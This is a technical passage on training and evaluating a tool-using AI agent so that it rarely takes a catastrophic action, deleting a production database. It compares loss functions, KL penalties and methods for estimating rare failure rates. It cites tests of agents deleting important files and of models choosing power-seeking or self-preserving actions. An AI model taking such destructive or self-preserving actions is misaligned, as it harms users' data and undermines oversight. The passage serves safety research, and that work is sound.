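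Reversing the sign of the imitation loss rewards the agent for moving away from the red team. KL divergence has no upper limit, so the reversed loss has no lower limit, the same problem as with the unbounded negative loss. A loss on the catastrophic action needs a minimum that the agent can reach or at least approach.

The mixed objective also changes the price of a deletion. In ordinary training, a deletion that costs C points produces a push of about Cπ(a) on its logit. A separate loss with gradient coefficient c produces a push of about λc, so it acts like a cost of

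C = λc / π(a)

If λ and c are both 1, a deletion with probability one in a million counts as a loss of a million points, and a deletion with probability one in ten million counts as a loss of ten million. A fixed valuation of the database would assign the same loss to both.

The distortion need not reduce reward much. Lipton and colleagues proved a bound for their fear model, which subtracts up to λ points when a catastrophe looks close. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, training on the altered reward lowers the average return by at most λε. Their argument also applies to any loss L that is never negative. The policy that maximises J − λL must score at least as well on that objective as the policy with the highest reward J, so its reward is lower by at most λ times the highest-reward policy's loss. If the highest-reward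 policy never deletes the database, its loss is zero and adding the penalty doesn't reduce the reward at all. However, this guarantee applies only to the policy that maximises the altered objective, and training may do damage before reaching it.

### Losses on a one-in-a-million action

The unlikelihood loss is

−log(1 − π(a))

The separate loss is zero when the agent never takes the action. Its gradient coefficient is π(a)/(1 − π(a)), or 0.000001 for the deletion, so it fades as exact weighting does. Adding this loss is nearly the same as raising the deletion's penalty by λ points, and λ would have to be about a million to produce a push of 1. The loss still works better than a large penalty in the reward, because GRPO's reward normalization can't shrink it. But with λ that large, the push would be more than 300,000 if the deletion's probability later rose to 0.3.

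Unlikelihood is especially unsuitable when applied to a whole command. An ordinary token with a probability of 0.9 has a coefficient of 9, which gives a push of 0.9 on its own logit. The loss would therefore penalise such harmless tokens 900,000 times as strongly as the one that names the production database.

A hinge loss on the log-probability is

max(0, log π(a) − log τ)

where τ is a threshold that the trainer chooses. Its coefficient is 1 while the deletion's probability is above τ, and 0 below it. With τ at one in a hundred million, the hinge pushes at full strength until the deletion has become a hundred times rarer, then stops. If the probability rises above τ again, the full push returns.

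Negative preference optimization, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed for making models forget text, fades gradually. Its loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (π(a)/π_ref(a))^β)

where π_ref is a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training, and β controls how fast the push fades. Writing x for (π(a)/π_ref(a))^β, the coefficient is

2x / (1 + x)

At the reference probability, x and the coefficient are both 1. With β = 0.1, a thousandfold fall in probability reduces x to 0.5 and the coefficient to 0.67, and a millionfold fall reduces the coefficient only to 0.40. With β = 1, a thousandfold fall would reduce it to 0.002. The coefficient cannot exceed 2, so a relapse can't produce an enormous update.

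The reference model has to stay fixed. If the trainer replaces it with the current model after every round, the coefficient returns to 1 each time and the push never fades. The method also responds only to how much the action's probability has changed relative to the reference, so it would at first push equally hard against an action with a reference probability of 0.3 and one with 10⁻¹².

With λ = 1, a reference probability of one in a million and a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the coefficients are:

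| Loss | Deletion at 0.3 | Deletion at 0.000001 | Deletion at 10⁻⁹ | Implied cost of a deletion at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.43 | 0.000001 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Hinge on log π(a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Negative preference optimization, β = 0.1 | 1.56 | 1 | 0.67 | 1,000,000 |
| LUFFY's reshaped probability | 0.19 | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |

### Why LUFFY's reshaping doesn't help

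The last row comes from LUFFY, the method in which Yan and colleagues reshape the probability x of each token borrowed from a stronger model to x/(x + 0.1). Differentiating this gives the coefficient

0.1x / (x + 0.1)²

which peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.1. Compared with using x itself, the reshaping strengthens tokens with probabilities below about 22% and weakens the rest. A token at 1% gets a coefficient of 0.083 instead of 0.01.

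This suits a good demonstration, where the aim is to make a somewhat unlikely step more common. The deletion's coefficient, however, stays tiny. Replacing the constant 0.1 with 0.000001 would raise it to 0.25, but it would fall to about 0.000003 if the agent relapsed and the deletion's probability rose to 0.3. The reshaped objective is nearly flat there, so the record would have almost no effect when the deletion most needed to be suppressed.

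*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2025) adds a separate imitation loss to GRPO and multiplies each expert token's contribution by p(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. Zhang and colleagues chose this weight partly to ignore extremely improbable tokens, which they found disruptive. A negative loss with the same weight would multiply the deletion's contribution by 0.000001.

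### Setting λ and the share of negatives

The effect of a given λ depends on how the trainer averages the loss. Suppose a batch contains 1,016 of the agent's own attempts and 8 stored deletions. If the trainer averages the loss over the 8 records separately, as the formula J − λL implies, their combined weight is λ. Adding more records makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change that weight. If the trainer averages over all 1,024 examples together, the combined weight is λ × 8/1,024, or about 0.0078λ, and doubling the number of records doubles it.

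The imitation loss of Zhang and colleagues averages over every token in the expert responses. If a negative loss were averaged this way over the whole command, the deciding token would get 1/40 of the gradient it would get alone, and in a 5,000-token trajectory it would get 1/5,000. Summing over tokens causes the opposite problem, making the added loss too strong. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds a loss for predicting what the environment will return, and warns that such a loss can dominate the sparse reward signal if its weight is large and fixed, because it produces gradients at many tokens.

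The force also has to be sufficient in a relapse. Suppose the reward function fails to notice that the database is gone and gives the deletion one extra point for freeing more space. Ordinary training then raises the deletion's logit with a push of π(a)(1 − π(a)). The separate loss lowers it with a push of λc(1 − π(a)), so it wins when

λc > π(a)

With λ = 0.01, a hinge loss easily outweighs the push toward the deletion while the deletion is rare, but not once its probability exceeds 1%. A λ that looks adequate early in training could therefore fail later. With λ = 1 or more, the hinge outweighs that push at any probability above its threshold. Unlikelihood does too, because π/(1 − π) is always greater than π. Unlikelihood with a moderate λ is therefore a reasonable guard against relapse, although it does almost nothing to make a rare action rarer.

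Some mixed objectives change the weight during training. Zhang and colleagues compared fixed weights on the imitation loss with one that decayed from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. The decaying weight worked better, and a fixed weight of 0.02 was no significant improvement on reinforcement learning alone. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* uses the weight

1 − (average reward / maximum reward)

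so that the extra loss fades as the agent improves. Lv and colleagues use a switch. If the share of correct answers among a model's eight attempts is above a threshold, the model learns from those attempts, and otherwise it imitates a stored solution.

These schedules make sense for demonstrations, which an agent can outgrow, but they would be a mistake for the deletion. An agent that completes all its tasks safely earns the maximum reward, so the second and third schemes would stop training it on the stored record just when its own attempts no longer include any deletions to learn from. Lipton and colleagues instead raised the weight on their fear model gradually from zero and then kept it at full strength. They found that this made training more stable.

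A constant λ can still unbalance the positive and negative gradients in a batch. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) argues that balancing the total positive and negative gradient is the key to stable reinforcement learning of language models. A trainer could apply this by comparing λc for the stored records with the coefficients on the agent's successful attempts, and reducing λ if the records' coefficients start to dominate.

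### Pairing the deletion with safe commands

None of these losses prevents the squeezing effect by itself. In the three-folder example, with a learning rate of 1, the hinge loss stops after three steps. By then, the probability of deleting the old logs has fallen from 0.1 to 0.008.

Pairing each deletion with a safe command gives the trainer some control over where the probability goes. A paired loss depends on the difference

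log π(safe) − log π(deletion)

With a separate logit for each action, increasing this difference raises the safe action's logit, lowers the deletion's logit by the same amount and leaves the other logits unchanged. If half the pairs use the temporary folder and half use the old logs, both safe logits rise equally, so the 9-to-1 balance between them doesn't change. If the trainer instead samples the safe commands from the agent, 90% of them will use the temporary folder. The average update is then exactly the same as penalising the deletion alone, so the squeezing effect returns in full. The safe half of each pair should therefore cover all the alternatives the trainer wants to preserve, not just the one the agent chooses most often.

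This calculation leaves out the similarity problem that Razin and colleagues found, which is still a risk when the two commands differ only in a folder name.

*Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (2022) uses a hinge loss that is zero once the better response's log-probability exceeds the worse one's by a fixed margin. The temporary folder, at probability 0.9, already leads the deletion by 13.7 in log-probability, so any margin below 13.7 produces no gradient.

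SLiC-HF, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), avoids this by measuring how much the lead has grown since the reference model. With a scale of 0.1 and a margin of 1, the loss keeps increasing the lead until it has grown by 10. The coefficient stays at 0.1 until then, however rare the deletion was at the start. If the safe command's probability stays the same, growth of 10 makes the deletion about 22,000 times less likely.

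### A KL penalty as protection

Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the penalty is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference, and trainers often estimate it from the difference in each token's log-probability. Adding it to the mixed objective gives

J − λL − κ KL(π, π_ref)

where κ sets its strength. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) describes the usual drawback, that the penalty prevents incoherent output but also limits how far the policy can move.

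For a rare action this drawback nearly disappears, because the penalty weights each action by its current probability. Consider two ways of making the deletion at least a hundred times rarer:

| Policy | Temporary folder | Old logs | Production database | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Same balance between the safe folders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0000009 |
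| After three steps with the hinge alone | 0.992 | 0.008 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.077 |

The KL penalty is almost zero for the second policy and about 80,000 times as large for the third. Once the hinge loss reaches zero, the KL penalty pulls the probabilities of the two safe folders back towards their original balance. This roughly triples the deletion's probability, and if it crosses the threshold, the hinge loss pushes it down again.

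The trainer has to measure the penalty in the situations where the damage occurs. If only one task in a thousand involves the production database, a penalty averaged over ordinary tasks will barely change when the model's behavior on that task does. The trainer would fix this by running the current model from the start of each stored record and measuring the KL divergence there, which takes a modest amount of compute.

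*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides evidence that KL divergence is the right quantity to monitor. They fine-tuned models on new tasks with reinforcement learning and with imitation, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the starting model, measured on the new task, regardless of the training method. A curve fitted to this KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Their measure swaps the two policies in the KL formula, but it ranks the policies in the table the same way, with 0.000004 for the second and 0.17 for the third.

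### Experiments on mixed and negative losses

No experiment in these works trains a tool-using language model with both on-policy reinforcement learning and a separate loss on stored catastrophic actions. The closest ones test parts of that combination.

Zhang and colleagues tested mixed objectives on tool use, but with good demonstrations. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 tasks with GRPO and 500 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, then measured how accurately it called functions on the BFCL benchmark:

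| Method | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 77.1 |
| One pass of imitation, then GRPO | 77.2 |
| LUFFY | 76.1 |
| GRPO plus imitation with a decaying weight | 77.6 |
| GRPO plus imitation weighted by p(1 − p) | 78.5 |

The gains are small, and LUFFY did slightly worse than GRPO alone despite using ten times as many expert solutions as the other methods. LUFFY did better in mathematics, where Lv and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks. It averaged 49.8%, compared with 43.1% for GRPO and 52.7% for their own switching method. Expert solutions probably help most when the model often fails without them. We can infer little from this about the deletion, where the agent almost always succeeds already.

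Shenfeld and colleagues ran a comparison that is more relevant to stored negative examples. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on science questions in four ways, with and without negative examples, using either the model's own answers or stored ones. Training on stored negatives, which were wrong answers from another model, caused about as much forgetting as plain imitation. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused much less. The researchers used a paired loss for the stored negatives because simply lowering the likelihood of the wrong answers was unstable. That instability supports using a bounded or paired loss, and the forgetting suggests that stored negatives need protection such as a KL penalty. But the experiment didn't combine stored negatives with reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the agent's own attempts would have limited the forgetting.

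*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) applied a paired loss to dangerous tool use. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent should infer that it must not delete important files. Plaut collected attempts from 27 models, had other models score them for safety and helpfulness, and used DPO to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of attempts whose scores clearly differed. DPO's gradient depends on how much the gap in log-probability between the two responses has changed from the reference model, so a rejected trajectory has an effect even if the model would almost never produce it.

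Training on safety made all four models much safer on new tasks, and 84% of the gain remained after a second round of training on helpfulness alone. This suggests that safety training can survive later updates, although Plaut notes that the helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective. Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, and training on both goals at once didn't improve this tradeoff. The data included attempts that were both safe and helpful, such as checking the files first and then deleting only the unimportant ones, but the models didn't learn to do this consistently.

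The models in Plaut's study started out unsafe, typically acting at the first opportunity, so they made mistakes often. The study doesn't show how the same loss affects an action with a probability of one in a million.

Common mistakes may not need a separate loss. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* trains the agent only on its own attempts. The agent tries each task four times, another model compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer one, and GRPO uses the number of wins as part of the reward. On a benchmark of harmful requests, this halved a 7B Qwen model's harm score from 0.18 to 0.09. Phi-4's harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, but its refusals of harmless requests fell from 43% to 19%. The comparisons can't teach the agent to avoid deleting the database if none of the four attempts deletes it.

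Of the researchers discussed here, only Lipton and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with a permanent store of catastrophes, and they did so with Q-learning in small games. In a toy game where the agent walks on a hill and must not fall off the edge, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while ordinary Q-learning agents kept relapsing. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the Q-learning agent its stored catastrophes more often, but this worked no better than ordinary Q-learning. They suggest that the agent needs to learn about the dangerous states leading up to a catastrophe. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but did not reduce how often the agent died.

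## Deciding whether a low probability is low enough

A trainer can use a separate loss to lower the probability of the deletion as much as necessary, but it may already be low enough. The agent in the example picks the production database only once in a million opportunities. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm losing the database would do, how often the agent will face the decision, and whether the probability is as low outside the recorded situation.

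### The case for leaving the action alone

Suppose losing a database costs as much as C successful tasks are worth, and every task involves one decision about what to delete. Removing the risk completely is then worth

0.000001 × C

tasks per attempt. With C at 100, further training isn't worthwhile if it lowers the agent's success rate by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. With C at 10,000, the limit is one percentage point.

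Further training can easily do that much damage through the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that under DPO this effect was stronger when the rejected response was already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, attributes the effect to "easy negatives". These are bad responses whose loss is already small but whose gradient remains too large.

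These are good reasons to avoid an unbounded penalty, but weaker reasons to do nothing, because a hinge loss stops pushing the probability down once it reaches a chosen threshold. The agent may also relapse, as happened in the Pong experiment. A trainer who accepts a low probability should therefore keep the record and check the action's probability regularly, even if the record contributes no gradient.

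### Ten million decisions

The main argument for keeping the signal is that a deployed agent makes a lot of decisions. Over ten million comparable decisions, a probability of one in a million gives

0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10

expected deletions. The chance of avoiding all of them is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. For a 99% chance of no deletion, the probability has to be about one in a billion, a thousand times lower than it is now. With a recomputed PPO denominator and a 20% reduction per batch, that would take 31 batches. With exact weights and a penalty of 1, it would take at least half a billion steps.

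But the expected number of deletions depends on the number of decisions rather than tasks. If only one task in a thousand gives the agent access to the production database, ten million tasks contain 10,000 such decisions and 0.01 expected deletions. The current probability would then be low enough for the same 99% chance of no deletions. Requiring a person to approve every deletion on a production server would further reduce the number of unprotected decisions, without any training.

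### The same decision in other states

A low probability in the recorded state doesn't guarantee a low one in other states. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the most effective rewrite.

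That example compares the original with the worst of 25 rewrites. The smallest estimates are also unreliable because the brute-force checks used only 10,000 samples. Still, the difference is so large that even a hundredfold error wouldn't change the conclusion. The requests were single questions, so we can be less certain that an agent's tool calls are equally sensitive to wording.

A few bad states can account for most of the risk. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common states, and the probability of the deletion is 1% in one of them and one in a million in each of the others. Ten million decisions would then lead to about 110 deletions, 100 of them in the one bad state, so eliminating the risk in all the other states would prevent only about ten.

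This favors collecting records from states where the agent is more likely to fail over training harder on the original record. Exact importance weights are also less of a problem in those states, because the ratio in the bad state is 10,000 times larger than in the original example.

Training on one state can also lower the probability in another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which aims to stop models from refusing harmless requests, uses a formula for this transfer. After a small training step on action a in state x, the log-probabilities in another state x′ change by approximately

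−η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, a)

where η is the learning rate. G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in x. K measures how similarly the model's parameters affect the logits in the two states, and A converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. If K is close to zero, the lesson stays in the recorded state. If K is large, the lesson carries over, possibly to states where deleting something is the right choice. A trainer therefore has to measure the effect in states that the training data leave out.

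### Scoring a known command

If the trainer already has the dangerous command, a single pass through the model gives the probability of every token in it, and their product is the probability of the whole command. Suppose each of the 39 ordinary tokens has a probability of 0.9. The command's probability is then

0.9³⁹ × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000000016

or about one in 60 million. This is much lower than the deciding token's one in a million, which applies only once the agent has written the opening of that command.

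The result is a lower bound on the risk in that state, because many other commands would destroy the same database. A thousand equally likely alternatives would raise the total to about 0.000016, well above one in a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how likely a model was to reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. In most of their tests, they scored one fixed harmful sentence, or one revealing keyword within it, because this needed only a single pass. In a smaller test, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. This was closer to the risk they cared about, but took much more computation.

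When the outcome depends on a single token, there is a useful compromise. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) needed accurate probabilities for words that a model almost never writes. They sampled from the model normally and recorded the target word's next-token probability at each position. The sum of these probabilities up to the word's first appearance is an unbiased estimate of the probability that it appears at all. Every sample contributes a positive number, even if the word never appears.

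To estimate the probability of the deletion, the trainer can run the agent normally and record the probability it assigns to the production database's name each time it is about to name something to delete. This covers all the ways the agent tends to begin the command. It misses other ways of causing the same harm, such as a script that deletes the parent folder. The estimate will also be too low if most of the risk comes from unusual states that the test runs never reach.

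### When testing finds no deletions

The most direct test is to run the agent many times in a sandbox and count deletions. If the probability is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This equals 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound after n attempts without a deletion is 3/n:

| Attempts without a deletion | Upper bound on the probability | Deletions this allows in ten million decisions |
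|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 0.0011 | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 | 10 |
| 3 billion | 0.000000001 | 0.01 |

The first row matches the size of a real test. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 attempts. We can't tell from such a result whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

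Three million attempts are also fewer than a developer would want. An agent whose true rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing them without a deletion. Even an agent ten times safer would delete the database at least once in about a quarter of such tests. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) consider direct sampling prohibitively expensive even for failure rates around one in 100,000.

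The attempts must also resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method for this, which takes anonymised conversations from an earlier model's deployment and has the new model write the next response. A trainer could similarly restart the agent from saved states just before it decides what to delete, which would avoid generating the whole task each time. This makes the tests more representative, but rare events remain hard to measure, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

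### Estimating rare outputs

Making the failure more common and calculating back, as Angell and colleagues did, reduces the number of samples. Reichherzer and colleagues do this with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. For every possible next token, they calculate how much the training changed its log-probability, then reverse that change and exaggerate it until failures are common. The setting α controls how far they go:

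log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) + constant

The trained model corresponds to α = −1 and the earlier one to α = 0. In the main example, a model should compare two secret codes without leaking information through the comparison's running time. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. The token probabilities in those failures show how quickly the failure rate changes with α, which is enough to extrapolate the rate back to α = −1.

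In 37 of 41 tests on versions of Qwen3-8B, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. About 1,000 labelled attempts were enough to estimate rates down to roughly one in 100,000. (*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, describes an earlier method of this kind that uses several values of α instead of one.) But all the tests used fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also requires safety training that changed the failure's probability, so it would be of little use if PPO had clipped the recorded deletion and training had left its probability unchanged.

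Reweighting the same samples with importance ratios was sometimes very inaccurate. In one test, its estimate was about 1% of the true rate because none of the model's usual failing programs appeared among the amplified failures. Extrapolation was off by no more than a third in that test, but in another its estimate was only 12% of the true rate.

Yang and colleagues estimate much lower probabilities by training a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. They tested over 300 events, with probabilities down to one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For single-word events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training of the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor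 of about 16, which is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

But most of these events were just the appearance of particular words. A deletion can happen in many more ways, and the copy may learn only some of them. Yang and colleagues warn that the importance weights can then look normal even though the estimate misses much of the true probability.

All these methods hold the input fixed and measure randomness in the output. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead varies the input and has the model always choose its most likely token. A bad action with a probability of one in a million on a given input therefore never happens on that input, but an unusual input could make that action the top choice. The paper tests transformers with one, two and four layers, using target tokens that were the top choice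 for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times per target, and Wu and Hilton calculated the true probabilities from about four billion random inputs.

One approach searched for inputs that produced the target, then used importance weights to correct for the search. The other modelled the distribution of the network's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail, without finding such an input. Both beat direct sampling, and the first was usually more accurate than the second.

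Parulekar and Liu (2026) retested these methods in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The earlier comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Without this adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. The best extrapolation method from the earlier study tended to overestimate, especially for these targets. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but the extrapolation method scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. A heavy penalty seems right for catastrophes, because an overestimate leads to some unnecessary training, while an estimate of zero might lead the developer to stop training altogether.

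Eshra and colleagues estimate how often a model does something rare, without access to its internals. They split the rare event into stages of increasing severity and multiply the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before, so six stages at 10% each give one in a million. This worked for excessively long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Deleting a database is harder to split into stages, because the database is usually either intact or gone. Their estimates also apply only to the artificial prompts they generate, not to real use.

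### Forecasting the worst states

Jones and colleagues address the problem of a few dangerous inputs more directly. They measure the probability of the bad output for a modest number of queries, fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate to a larger deployment. On their curve, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose a trainer measures the deletion's probability in 1,000 states. It is at least one in a million in the riskiest 1% of states, and at least one in 10,000 in the riskiest 0.1%. Between these two points −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds, and the forecast continues at the same rate:

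| Share of states at least this risky | −log p | Probability of the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |

An agent that looks safe in 99% of the tested states could therefore have a nearly 2% chance of deleting the database in the worst of 100,000 states.

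In tests on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They also tested whether different system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 where developers most need a forecast, on questions where no tested prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not.

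These forecasts assume that deployment resembles the test set, which is a big assumption for an agent that will encounter new servers and tools. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method tends to overestimate risk in typical cases. That safety margin shrinks when the test set misses a rare type of input on which the model often fails.

### Diagnostics for a training run

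During training, a trainer can't run three million attempts after every update, but can cheaply monitor whether the stored deletions are having any effect. The patterns below follow from the mechanisms described earlier:

| Measurement | Silence | Useful learning | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding tokens clipped on the first pass | All, or none if the weight is tiny | Few or none | Few or none |
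| Gradient norm from the deciding tokens | Near zero from the start | Clear at first, then fading | Stays high or spikes |
| Log-probability of the deletion in recorded states | Flat, or drifting | Falls, then levels off | Keeps falling |
| Log-probability of the deletion in held-out states | Flat, or drifting | Also falls | Falls along with that of safe actions |
| Entropy on ordinary work | Little change | Little change | Drops sharply |
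| Success on ordinary tasks | Little change | Little change | Eventually falls |

The trainer should calculate the clipped fraction separately for good and bad examples, and for stored records and the agent's own attempts. Even then, the average over a whole stored command is misleading, because if PPO clips only the deciding token in a 40-token record, the clipped fraction is 2.5%, which looks harmless. If the trainer recomputes the denominator, clipping on later passes is normal and means the probability has already fallen by 20%.

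Stored good examples need checking too. With the red team's probability in the denominator, the safe command to delete the temporary folder has a ratio of 3, so PPO clips examples of it when their advantage is positive. The trainer might think the safe commands are balancing the harmful deletions when neither has any gradient.

The gradient norm, which measures the gradient's size, has a similar problem. The 39 harmless tokens can produce a normal norm even when the deciding token contributes nothing, so the trainer should compute the norm for the deciding token alone. Dividing that norm by the one the same token's gradient would have at full weight gives the size of the gradient coefficient.

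A gradient near zero can also mean that training has succeeded, for example when a hinge loss has reached its threshold. The log-probability distinguishes the two cases. Under a hinge with a threshold of 10⁻⁸, it should fall from −13.8 to about −18.4 before the gradient disappears. Other examples in the batch can also change the log-probability, so the best way to find the cause is a short comparison run without the stored records.

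If the log-probability falls in the recorded states but not in the held-out ones, the agent has learned to avoid one command in one situation. The held-out set should include reworded tasks, other servers and other tools, and the trainer should look at the worst states as well as the average. Suppose the deletion has a probability of one in a billion in 99 states and 10% in the hundredth. The average log-probability corresponds to a risk of about one in 800 million, but the average probability is one in 1,000.

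Collapse shows up in the log-probabilities of safe alternatives earlier than in task success. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a small model, Pythia-410M, DPO could make both preferred and rejected responses less likely, and that the drop was disproportionately large for responses that were already improbable. A trainer who monitored only the gap between preferred and rejected responses would have thought training was going well.

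In the three-folder example, three steps against the deletion at a learning rate of 1 cut the entropy of the choice from 0.33 to 0.05 without changing task success. Entropy averaged over all the agent's work might not show the drop either, so the trainer should also measure entropy in the states where the agent decides what to delete.
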